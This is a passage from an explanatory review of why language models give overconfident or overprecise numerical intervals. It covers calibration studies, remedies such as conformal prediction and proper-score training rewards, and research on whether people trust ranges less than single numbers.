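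Preference training can affect stated confidence more directly, because reward models respond to it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of each response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when people had originally rejected the response. The paper also tested two models on common-sense questions before and after preference training. Before it, the models gave a wide range of confidence scores, but afterward they mostly gave scores near the top.

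A reward model with this bias might score "a 95% chance of 10 to 16 weeks" higher than "an 80% chance of 10 to 16 weeks". The interval would then become overprecise without narrowing, because its stated probability would be too high. Leng and colleagues didn't test intervals, so this too is an inference.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Comparisons of whole models show that calibration usually gets worse somewhere in post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less calibrated after reinforcement learning.

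Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated this comparison with six open-weight models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to options A, B, C and D. They also tested the post-trained models with and without the chat format, which labels text as the user's or the assistant's. The table shows calibration error in percentage points.

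| Model | Before post-training | After post-training, without chat format | After post-training, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Calibration error increased in every model, although accuracy rose by almost five points on average. Within each family, calibration error increased more in the smaller model. The models behind the leading assistants are probably much larger than any of these, so the effect on them may be smaller.

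The comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding single answers. Post-training usually combines imitation of sample answers, preference training and correct-or-incorrect rewards, and any of these could have caused the change. Multiple-choice questions with only four options also provide little evidence about how a model would spread its probabilities over a continuous quantity such as a waiting time.

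Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to write down, as a percentage, how confident they were in each option. Even the pretrained models did badly, with an average calibration error of 39 points, compared with 61 points for the post-trained models in the chat format. Pretrained models aren't trained to follow instructions, so some of the 39 points may come from not following the prompt. Even so, much of the error in written confidence seems to exist before post-training. This matters for intervals because an assistant's 80% interval is also a written statement of confidence.

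The post-trained models also stated confidence that was 18 percentage points higher on average when the prompt presented an answer as their own than when the same answer came from the user. An assistant that has already told a homeowner "12 weeks" might therefore give a narrower interval than one that hasn't yet given an estimate, but the study didn't test this.

### Other possible causes

Pretraining alone could make a model's intervals too narrow, because models learn from what people write and people's intervals tend to be too narrow. If the 90% intervals in the training text contained the true value only half the time, a model that imitated them perfectly would write intervals that did the same. Its token probabilities would still be calibrated in the sense that pretraining optimizes for, because they would match the text. This would explain how a pretrained model can have well-calibrated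 token probabilities but poorly calibrated written confidence.

Models may also use confidence levels poorly. GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed with the confidence level requested, and its 60% intervals on general knowledge were too wide. If training rewards had simply made models more precise, those intervals should have been too narrow as well. Michael and colleagues found a similar mix of overconfidence and underconfidence on questions with right and wrong answers. Overall, the 11 models they tested stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading passages, where they did well.

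Sometimes the model lacks the information. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A town's typical permit delay may not appear in the text at all. But this lack of information causes overprecision only if the model fails to detect it.

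Faulty test questions can also lower coverage, but they are unlikely to cause a large difference between two versions of a model that answered the same questions.

Evidence from reasoning models suggests that single-answer training isn't the main cause of overprecision. These models have presumably had the most training with correct-or-incorrect rewards, yet in the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues their stated probabilities were much closer to the truth than those of chat models. The comparison is imperfect because reasoning models also work through problems at length and are often more capable in general. Still, if rewards for single answers were the main cause, reasoning models should have done worse than chat models. The rewards probably make overprecision worse in some settings, especially on unfamiliar questions, but models are already prone to it after pretraining.

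Researchers could test this with two copies of one pretrained model and a set of numerical questions whose answers have been carefully checked. They would train one copy only to follow the answer format, and train the other to do that while also rewarding it for correct single numbers. They would then ask both copies for 50%, 80% and 95% intervals on new questions. If training for single answers makes models overprecise, the second copy's intervals should miss the correct answer more often than the first copy's.

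| Main cause of narrow intervals | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Rewards for single numbers | The copy trained on single numbers has clearly lower coverage than the other copy |
| Overprecise human text | Both copies have low coverage, and their intervals are about equally narrow |
| Weak grasp of probability levels | Both copies give nearly the same interval at 50% and at 95% |
| Missing information | Coverage rises sharply when the prompt includes the relevant records |
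| Faulty test questions | Coverage rises when the researchers correct the listed answers |

Several of these causes could act at once, so the researchers would need to compare the sizes of their effects. Park and colleagues have already done most of this work by training versions of one model on numerical questions with different rewards. The remaining step is to ask each version to state an interval in its written answer.

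## How can a model's intervals be made more reliable?

Developers can improve a model's intervals without knowing why they are too narrow. They can reword the prompt, which takes almost no effort, or go as far as retraining the model. Researchers have tested most of these methods on puzzles, exam questions or scientific data rather than forecasts, so the gains may differ for a forecasting question such as how long a permit will take.

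### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to ask for a specific confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 90% intervals instead of ranges with no stated level, coverage rose by about seven percentage points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The average interval score also improved from 11.44 to 7.32 for GPT-5.4 and from 10.71 to 7.00 for Opus 4.6. Some of that gain probably comes from a fairer test, since the other prompt didn't tell the models to target 90%.

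Both models' coverage was still about 15 points short of 90%. A user could compensate by asking for a 95% interval and treating it as an 80% one. This might work with GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, which widen their intervals when asked for higher confidence, but not with GPT-4o-mini, whose coverage hardly changed with the confidence level requested. Without a record of the model's past answers, the user can't tell how much higher a level to request.

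Asking a model to reason about its uncertainty helps a little. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained only to give correct answers to HotpotQA questions. Its calibration error fell from 37 to 34 percentage points on HotpotQA and from 46 to 39 on six other tests.

A prompt can also request several quantiles. Qin and Andriushchenko ask for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, while *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) has forecasting systems report seven quantiles, which yield 50%, 80% and 90% intervals. Requesting more quantiles records more of the distribution, but no published test appears to compare this with asking for a single interval. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested a related idea, asking for five different estimates of one probability, and found that it did not uniformly reduce bias.

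Asking for a whole distribution doesn't make a model's forecasts cautious either. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models how much faster one program would run than another on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI. The models gave a probability for each of eight ranges. Their probabilities for the range they rated most likely were badly calibrated, with errors from 40 points for DeepSeek-V4 to 62 points for Gemini-3 Flash.

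### Repeating the question and combining answers

If the interval in a single answer is too narrow, the spread of many answers might be more realistic. A user can ask the model the same question, say, 50 times and take the 10th and 90th percentiles of the replies as the ends of an 80% interval. This captures the random variation between replies but misses any error that they share.

Suppose a model is asked many times how long a permit takes in a particular town. Across towns, the error in its average reply has a standard deviation of 8 weeks, because the model misjudges some towns. Individual replies about a town vary around their average with a standard deviation of only 3 weeks. If both follow a bell curve, the middle 80% of the replies extends 3.8 weeks on either side of the average and contains the actual wait only 37% of the time. A calibrated 80% interval would extend about 10 weeks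 on either side. Asking 1,000 times doesn't help, because more replies only give a more exact estimate of the 3-week standard deviation.

A developer can also ask for an interval several times and combine the answers. Bahaj and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, either averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately or taking the union, which runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. The table shows coverage averaged over five requested confidence levels. The average requested level is 79%.

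| Questions | One interval | Average of three | Union of three | Union of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | 18.3% | 18.7% | 33.9% | 55.0% |
| Medicine | 60.3% | 56.5% | 70.6% | 81.8% |
| General knowledge | 68.0% | 65.2% | 76.1% | 84.6% |

Averaging the bounds of several replies is unlikely to raise coverage much, because the result is only as wide as the average interval. A single error can also distort the average. If two replies are "90 to 110" and a third is "900 to 1,100" because of a mistake in units, the average is "360 to 440", which none of the replies supports. Taking the median of each bound would give "90 to 110".

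The union covers more because it is wider, and it keeps growing as the developer adds replies. It therefore has no confidence level of its own. Bahaj and colleagues don't report interval scores, so it isn't clear whether the extra coverage was worth the width.

Bahaj and colleagues also showed the model several of its earlier intervals and asked it to pick the best one and propose a better one. Its picks did about as well as a single interval, but its new proposals did worse, with coverage of 58.9% on general knowledge and 51.0% on medicine. Psychology research cited in the paper finds that people tend to improve when they see other people's answers, but a model that rereads its own replies gets no outside information.

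Different models are more likely to make different mistakes, but the width of the combined interval depends on how a developer combines their forecasts. For the two bots whose forecasts centered on 90 and 110, averaging the bounds of their 80% intervals would give about 94 to 106, which is no wider than either bot's own interval. Averaging their probabilities would give a much wider interval, 86 to 114. With either method, models trained on much the same text may share a mistake, and their agreement would make the combined interval too narrow.

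Epstein and colleagues propose combining many 80% intervals by taking the 0.1 quantile of the lower bounds and the 0.9 quantile of the upper bounds, instead of averaging them. The method follows from their "perception tunnel" theory, in which each reply reflects a random slice of the true distribution. If each slice holds 65% of the distribution, the lower bounds fall evenly between the distribution's 6.5th and 41.5th percentiles. A tenth of the way along that range is the 10th percentile, the correct lower bound for an 80% interval. They prove that the method works for slices of any size, but they didn't test it, and the theory doesn't easily explain some of the evidence on coverage. Repeated sampling also can't recover a part of the distribution that every reply misses.

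### Reading the token probabilities

A developer with access to token probabilities can see alternatives the model didn't write down, without asking repeatedly. Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer each estimation puzzle with one whole number, the power of ten, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They rescaled the whole numbers' probabilities to add up to 1, then selected numbers in order, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passed the requested confidence level. The interval runs from the smallest number selected to the largest.

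Suppose the model gives these invented probabilities.

| Power of ten | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 13 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

For a 90% interval, the procedure collects 12, 13, 14 and 3. The interval therefore runs from 3 to 14, although the model gives no probability to anything between 3 and 11. Without the 3, it would run from 12 to 14 and be less than a fifth as wide.

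Epstein and colleagues can also flatten or sharpen the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. They choose T on a separate set of questions. At T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1.

At the 90% level, this method raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage by 22 points but worsened its interval score by 5.4. Stray values may have caused the worse score. Every answer that the new intervals recovered had been at least one power of ten outside the written interval, so covering it removed a penalty of at least 20 points. Covering another 22% of answers would therefore improve the average score by at least 4.4 points. For the score to worsen by 5.4 points anyway, the intervals must have widened by an average of almost ten powers of ten, unless the remaining misses also moved further away.

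GPT-4o-mini's probabilities contained uncertainty that its written intervals left out, but that doesn't mean they contained the right interval. The intervals based on those probabilities were wider and captured more answers. That gain outweighed the extra width at the 95% and 99% levels, but at 90% the extra width wasn't placed well enough. The two kinds of interval also came from different prompts, since the model could reason briefly before writing an interval but not before giving a single number.

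The method couldn't be used with the Anthropic and xAI models in the same test because they didn't expose enough token probabilities. It also takes more work when an answer spans several tokens than when it is a two-digit power of ten. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) avoids repeated sampling by training a small separate model to read quantiles from the language model's internal activity. This requires less computation, but the quantiles will be too narrow if the language model's own distribution is too narrow.

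### Correcting intervals with past misses

Conformal prediction measures how far past outcomes fell outside a model's intervals and widens the next interval accordingly, without using the model's reasoning. Suppose an assistant gave 80% intervals for the waits on ten earlier permits, with these invented results. The miss is the number of weeks by which the actual wait fell outside the interval. If the wait fell inside, the miss is negative and its size is the distance to the nearer bound.

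| Interval (weeks) | Actual wait | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 20 | 17 | −3 |
| 10 to 16 | 12 | −2 |
| 12 to 18 | 17 | −1 |
| 6 to 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 to 13 | 14 | 1 |
| 8 to 14 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 to 12 | 15 | 3 |
| 12 to 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 to 14 | 19 | 5 |
| 11 to 15 | 23 | 8 |

Only four of the ten intervals contained the actual wait. To choose the correction, the developer ranks the misses from smallest to largest. The rank to use is the number of past cases plus one, multiplied by the desired coverage level and rounded up. Here 11 × 0.8 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the correction is the ninth-smallest miss, 5 weeks. If the assistant's next interval is 10 to 16 weeks, the corrected interval is 5 to 21 weeks. If the assistant's intervals had been too wide, the ninth-smallest miss would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed them.

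If the new permit resembles the old ones, its miss is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among the 11 misses. It therefore has a 9 in 11 chance, or 82%, of being no larger than the ninth-smallest old miss, in which case the corrected interval contains the actual wait. This holds regardless of how the model produced its intervals or how bad they were.

Higher confidence levels need more data. With ten permits, a 95% interval would require the eleventh-smallest miss, which doesn't exist. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past cases, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. Coverage also varies more when the sample is small. The 82% is an average over all the sets of ten permits that the developer might have had, and the true coverage for any one set could easily be 70% or 93%. With 500 past cases, it would usually be within about two points of the target.

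The basic method moves both bounds by the same amount, but five of the six misses here were late permits. Correcting each bound separately, with a 10% chance of a miss on each side, would give 8 to 24 weeks. This interval is the same width as 5 to 21 weeks and fits the pattern of delays better.

Epstein and colleagues used 500 puzzles to set the correction and another 500 to test it. Coverage came close to the nominal level for all three models. GPT-4o-mini's interval scores also improved at every level.

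| Level | Written intervals | From token probabilities | After conformal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Across the three models, the average score fell by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level. But the correction widens every interval by the same number of powers of ten, including those for puzzles the model could answer easily. A score of 109 can also reflect very wide intervals, so reliable 99% intervals on these puzzles may be too wide to be useful.

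### When the past stops being a guide

Conformal prediction assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their probabilities. This assumption can fail in forecasting because circumstances change. If the town moves to online applications or loses half its inspectors, last year's misses are a poor guide to this year's.

Mai and Kang (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*, show how much coverage can fall. They used statistical models, not language models, to forecast how many first-year students would join each university program in Vietnam. Their 90% conformal intervals covered 89.3% of outcomes in 2024. Coverage fell to 74.6% in 2025, when the government merged separate early-admission rounds into a single round and students took a redesigned graduation exam for the first time. The intervals' width had been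 based on a year when most outcomes were easy to guess. In 2024, 62.8% of programs enrolled exactly as many students as their published quota allowed, compared with 10.4% of comparable programs in 2025.

A developer can break exchangeability by changing a model or its settings, even if the world stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models while varying temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and the numerical precision of the model's stored weights. On a multiple-choice test with a 90% target, where the method returns a set of options instead of a range, coverage was 90.2% when the settings stayed the same. When the correction came from one combination of settings and the model ran with another, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the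 worst mismatch. Other mismatches did little harm or raised coverage above the target. Companies replace the models behind their assistants every few months, so a correction calculated for one model may not suit its successor.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new one, and reports better coverage than the standard method when the subject changes. Its tests were multiple-choice too. Weighting helps only if the record contains similar questions. An assistant can be asked how long a permit will take and then what the price of oil will be, and errors measured in weeks can't be used to correct an interval in dollars. A service that forecasts only permits could build a suitable record much more easily than a general assistant.

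Even when the past is a good guide, the promised coverage is an average over many questions and isn't guaranteed for any one of them. In Mai and Kang's 2024 results, intervals of constant width covered 90.4% of programs overall, but 93.0% of the smallest fifth and only 86.8% of the largest. Scaling the width to the size of the errors expected for each program made coverage somewhat more even, with a range of 86.5% to 91.6%. A homeowner with an unusual building plan could be in a group whose coverage is far below 80%, even if overall coverage is 80%.

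### Training with proper scores

Retraining could improve the intervals themselves. The model would write an 80% interval for a question whose answer is known but hidden from it, and the developer would use the negative of the interval score as the reward. With the permit table's probabilities, the average reward would be −22 for "10 to 24 weeks", −30 for "10 to 16 weeks", and −1,000 for "0 to 1,000 weeks". The single value "10 weeks", scored as an interval with no width, would average −53. Unlike a reward for exact answers or for any range that contains the truth, this reward encourages informative intervals. Pinball loss would do the same for one quantile at a time.

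Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their logarithmic interval score as a reward but haven't tried it. A model that confuses millions with billions would lose about 138 points on a 90% interval, when the average loss is typically around 7, so a few such mistakes could dominate the training. Capping the penalty would limit the damage, but for very uncertain questions it would restore the old incentive to report a single number, because the penalty for even a huge miss couldn't exceed the cap.

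Damani and colleagues go further by rewarding a model for both its answer and its stated probability of being right. The model gets one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For "10 weeks", which has a 35% chance of being right, the model averages 0.12 points if it states 35% confidence and −0.24 if it states 95%. The average is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance. Choosing the likelier answer also raises the score, since "12 weeks", with a 25% chance of being right, averages only 0.06 at 25% confidence.

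The logarithmic score would not work here, because the model would do best by giving answers it knew to be wrong. Answering "10 weeks" with honest confidence would score −0.30 on average, while answering "a million weeks" with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is bounded.

The table compares models trained with this reward and models trained on correctness alone. It shows calibration error in percentage points.

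| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness and Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 40 | 46 | 21 |
| Math | Math | 39 | 26 | 10 |
| Math | Five other tests | 45 | 49 | 25 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was only slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% for the correctness reward. But the model learns how likely one answer is to be right, not how far off it might be. Under the permit table, "10 weeks, 35% sure" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show that the wait could be 40 weeks.

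Park and colleagues base the training reward directly on the spread of a model's numerical answers. The model gives 12 answers to each question, and the researchers grade the set with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The grade is half the average distance between answers minus the answers' average distance from the true value. Each answer's reward is the amount by which the grade would drop without it.

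In one example, the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error penalizes 8 most because it is furthest from the truth. Under the CRPS reward, 8 and 4 each earn 0.36 points, while 3 earns only 0.11. The 8 scores well because it is the only answer above the true value, whereas 3 adds little that 4 doesn't already provide.

This reward cut the average coverage gap to 3 points and also improved the predictions. On the running time of code, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.60 to 0.66. However, the reward shapes the spread of many answers, and a homeowner normally sees only one. An assistant would have to sample repeatedly internally and turn the results into an interval.

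Some proper scores train models better than others. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on their question about program speeds. They rewarded it for choosing the correct range, and in two versions added a Brier score or a CRPS for the probabilities it gave to all eight ranges.

| Reward | Calibration error (percentage points) | Average error in predicted speedup |
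|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1 | 0.64 |
| Correct range only | 41.0 | 0.76 |
| Correct range and CRPS | 41.6 | 0.74 |
| Correct range and Brier score | 33.5 | 0.77 |

The Brier score did better than the CRPS on both ranking and calibration, although Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to rank programs better because it gives credit for near misses. That credit may explain the difference in calibration. If the model puts all its probability on the range next to the correct one, it loses 1 point under their Brier score but only 0.14 under their CRPS, so the CRPS does little to discourage misplaced certainty. Their calibration measure also uses only the confidence in the most likely range, which suits the Brier score. They didn't test interval coverage.

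All three rewards increased the average error of the single best guess, so a developer who needs one number might prefer the untrained model. However, the confidence of the model trained with the Brier score is a better guide to which of its forecasts to trust. Rewarding only the correct range weakened the link between confidence and the size of errors, while adding the Brier score made that link stronger than before training.

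### Does better calibration carry over to new subjects?

A general assistant needs calibration that extends beyond the questions used in training. Damani and colleagues found that calibration partly carried over to other tests. Training on HotpotQA roughly halved calibration error on six other tests, to 21 points, but this was still seven times the error on HotpotQA itself. On unfamiliar tests, the model also gave conflicting answers confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

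A separate model trained to judge whether the answers were correct did almost as well, with errors of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on the other tests. However, this method requires running two models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparing the two approaches with equal data, models and computing power.

Evidence about real forecasts comes mostly from questions about whether an event will happen. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents with the Brier score on such questions. The survey describes another model, trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from the news, whose calibration was tested outside its training data but not in expert tournaments or with real money. Park and colleagues and Khan and colleagues worked with numbers, but trained and tested on the same kinds of scientific or programming task. Nobody appears to have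 published a test of whether training a language model with the interval score improves its intervals for future quantities on subjects it hasn't practiced.

A developer of a permit service would be wise to keep checking the intervals after retraining the model. The service could apply a conformal correction based on recent permits and recalculate the correction whenever the town changes its rules or the developer changes the model.

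## Do people trust a range less than a single number?

People usually don't trust a range less than a single number, as long as it comes with a best guess. In large experiments, they trusted such answers about as much as a single number and followed them slightly more often. They reacted less well when the range came without a best guess, when the adviser expressed doubt only in words, and when the range was too wide to be useful.

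### Accurate or informative

A wide range is more likely to be right, but it tells the listener less. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, call this a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and they ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, describe one of the questions. Participants learned that the air distance between Chicago and New York is 713 miles, then chose between two estimates, 730 to 780 miles and 700 to 1,500 miles. Although only the wide range included the correct distance, 90% preferred the narrow one.

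The preference for the narrow estimate is defensible. If both estimates were 90% intervals, the narrow one would have an interval score of 390 (a width of 50, plus 20 for each of the 17 miles by which it missed) and the wide one would score 800, where lower is better. But a range of 650 to 850 miles, which contains the true distance, would score 200 and beat the narrow estimate. The participants' choice therefore shows that people reject a nearly useless range, but not that they prefer a narrow miss to every range that contains the right answer.

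People who give estimates face the same trade-off. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. Those who knew little often gave answers too narrow to meet the required level of confidence, apparently because a wide enough answer would have been so uninformative. They could avoid this problem when "don't know" was an option.

Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue that an estimate should be judged by more than its calibration, because it is also a message to someone who will use it. In a co-written forum post, Matthew Mandelkern suggests that people whose ranges are too narrow may be trying to say something useful rather than being overconfident.

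This defense doesn't work for an assistant that attaches a probability to its range. A homeowner who hears "an 80% chance of 10 to 12 weeks" will plan around the 80%, but the probability from the permit table is only 60%. The assistant can keep the short, informative range and avoid overprecision by saying "a 60% chance of 10 to 12 weeks" instead.

### Precision as a sign of confidence

People also take exact numbers as a sign that the speaker is confident. In 2014, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer showed volunteers other people's supposed answers to geography questions. The volunteers judged people who gave more significant digits to be more confident, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* gives the example of 20.85 miles compared with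 21 miles.

In a second experiment, 163 people played a paid game in which they guessed the prices of items. Audience members suggested prices such as "$60" or "$63", and the players chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. Players preferred those who had given more precise numbers. But every suggestion was a single number, so the game didn't test whether players would have preferred "$63" to "$55 to $70".

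The effect also depends on who is speaking. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that precise wording stops influencing people once they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or cooperation. An assistant that answers "83 days" may therefore gain credibility only with a homeowner who already believes it knows something about permits.

Narrow ranges can impress people too. Teigen and colleagues asked 250 people about two geologists who had predicted how far lava would flow from a volcano. One predicted 25 to 35 km and the other 5 to 55 km. About 88% thought the geologist with the narrower range was more certain, and 87% thought this geologist used more advanced models. Nothing in the story explained why one range was narrower.

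### Adding a range to a best guess

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that participants did not dislike advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who called one event "more likely" than another. But participants rated confident advisers above advisers who said they were "not sure". In the 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

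Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* adds that most participants choosing between advisers leaned toward the one who included uncertainty, but they objected when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". This raises a doubt about OpenAI's default guidance, which favors phrases such as "It might be" over percentages. The studies didn't test that phrase, but it sounds more like "not sure" than a range like "10 to 16 weeks" does.

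Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, measured whether people follow advice, rather than whether they like it, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted a quantity, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw an adviser's best guess. Half also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points around a best guess of 45. Participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and earned a bonus if the number they submitted was accurate. The table shows how often they chose the adviser's number in five of the studies.

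| Prediction | Participants | Best guess only | Best guess and interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball scores | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Baseball hits | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Baseball hits, with random advice | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Football points | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Answers to a survey | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.7% |

The interval raised the rate of following by about three percentage points on average in the sports studies. The effect is small but fairly consistent. The rate rose in 11 of the 12 studies, significantly in seven, and fell only in the study shown in the second row.

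Two of the studies measured how far people moved toward the advice instead of asking them to choose. Suppose a homeowner expects a permit to take 8 weeks, an assistant says 12, and the homeowner settles on 10. The homeowner has moved half the distance, so the "weight of advice" is 0.5. When 3,622 people predicted how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by August 1, 2020, the average weight was 0.48 when the advice was a best guess alone and 0.52 when the same guess came with a 95% interval.

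The extra persuasion depended little on whether the advice was good. In the study with random advice, participants' own predictions were more accurate than the adviser's, but adding an interval still made them choose the adviser's number more often. Another baseball study compared good and random advice and found no sign that the interval's effect differed between the two.

The width of the interval hardly mattered either. In the survey study, people followed advice with a 75% interval 40.6% of the time and advice with a 95% interval 40.8% of the time. They also rated the adviser's best guess as more accurate when it came with an interval, even though the guess was the same. The 95% intervals were less than twice as wide as the 75% ones, so a much wider range might have made people less likely to follow the advice.

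One explanation is that people use the interval to check their own guess. Gaertig and Simmons compared participants whose first guess fell inside the adviser's interval with those whose guess fell outside it. In the COVID-19 study, adding the interval raised the weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56 when the guess fell outside it, and lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37 when the guess fell inside. Gaertig and Simmons had not planned this analysis, but most of the other studies also showed a larger increase when the guess fell outside the interval.

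If this explanation is right, overprecise intervals could be especially persuasive, because a narrower interval excludes more people's guesses. A homeowner whose neighbor waited 24 weeks might expect the same. "An 80% chance of 10 to 16 weeks" would make that guess seem unreasonable, while "10 to 24 weeks" would not. Language models' intervals are usually too narrow, so they could lead people to abandon reasonable guesses. The experiments didn't test this, since their intervals mostly came from past results, betting odds or published COVID-19 models.

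### Ranges, words and trust

Gaertig and Simmons always kept the best guess when they added an interval. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) also tested replacing the number with a range, and compared ranges with words. Its five experiments had 5,780 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a minimum and a maximum, or read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

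| Form of the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust for the range was not statistically significant in this experiment. But when van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, they found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

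The comparison between the range and the sentence isn't entirely fair, because only the range showed how far off the estimate might be. A sentence that gave the size of the possible error, such as "within about 5%", might have done better.

In the third experiment, 1,200 people read a news story about a fall in UK unemployment. Three of its eight versions gave the same limits in different ways:

| Wording | Change in trust compared with "116,000" alone |
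|---|---|
| "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | No significant change |
| "between 17,000 and 215,000" | Fell by about half a point |
| "116,000 (±99,000)" | Fell by about half a point |

The range therefore reduced trust when it replaced the best guess, but not when it came after the best guess. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing an assistant that answers only "10 to 16 weeks", but it is a single experiment with an unusually wide range. The "±" result varied between experiments. In a later one on migration, with a national sample, neither "±" nor a range after the number significantly reduced trust.

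Readers seem to notice the presence of a range more than its width. In the second experiment, doubling or halving the range around an unemployment figure did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that, without context, readers could not tell whether the range was large or small. Users might have the same problem when an assistant gives a range for an unfamiliar quantity, and an overly narrow range would then look as honest to them as a calibrated one.

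The last experiment took place on the live BBC News website. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The 1,531 readers who completed a survey rated the figure as slightly more uncertain when it had a range, but their trust in it didn't differ significantly. All five experiments concerned estimates of past or present facts, and people may expect more precision from a government statistic than from a forecast.

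### When people want a single number

Whether an outcome seems knowable can change which answer people prefer. *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, a conference presentation by Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), describes a study in which 199 people evaluated statements about the total points in two basketball games between the same teams. One game had taken place three days earlier and the other was due that night. The statements for each game gave the total as 203 points, 200 to 205, 190 to 220, 170 to 230, or 140 to 260. Participants preferred narrower answers for the finished game, but for the upcoming game they preferred answers that were neither very narrow nor very wide.

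People can also disagree about whether an outcome is knowable. In another study, 299 participants judged financial advice, contractors' bids and climate projections. The more random they thought an outcome was, the more they favored a range, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43. Rude and colleagues then had people read articles that presented legal settlements or weight loss as either knowable or random. The "random" articles moved preferences toward ranges, although one of the four comparisons fell just short of statistical significance.

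A homeowner who thinks the planning office issues building permits on a fixed schedule may take "10 to 16 weeks" as a sign that the assistant hasn't checked. The same range may seem more reasonable if the assistant explains that the wait depends on the inspectors' workload and on whether they ask for changes.

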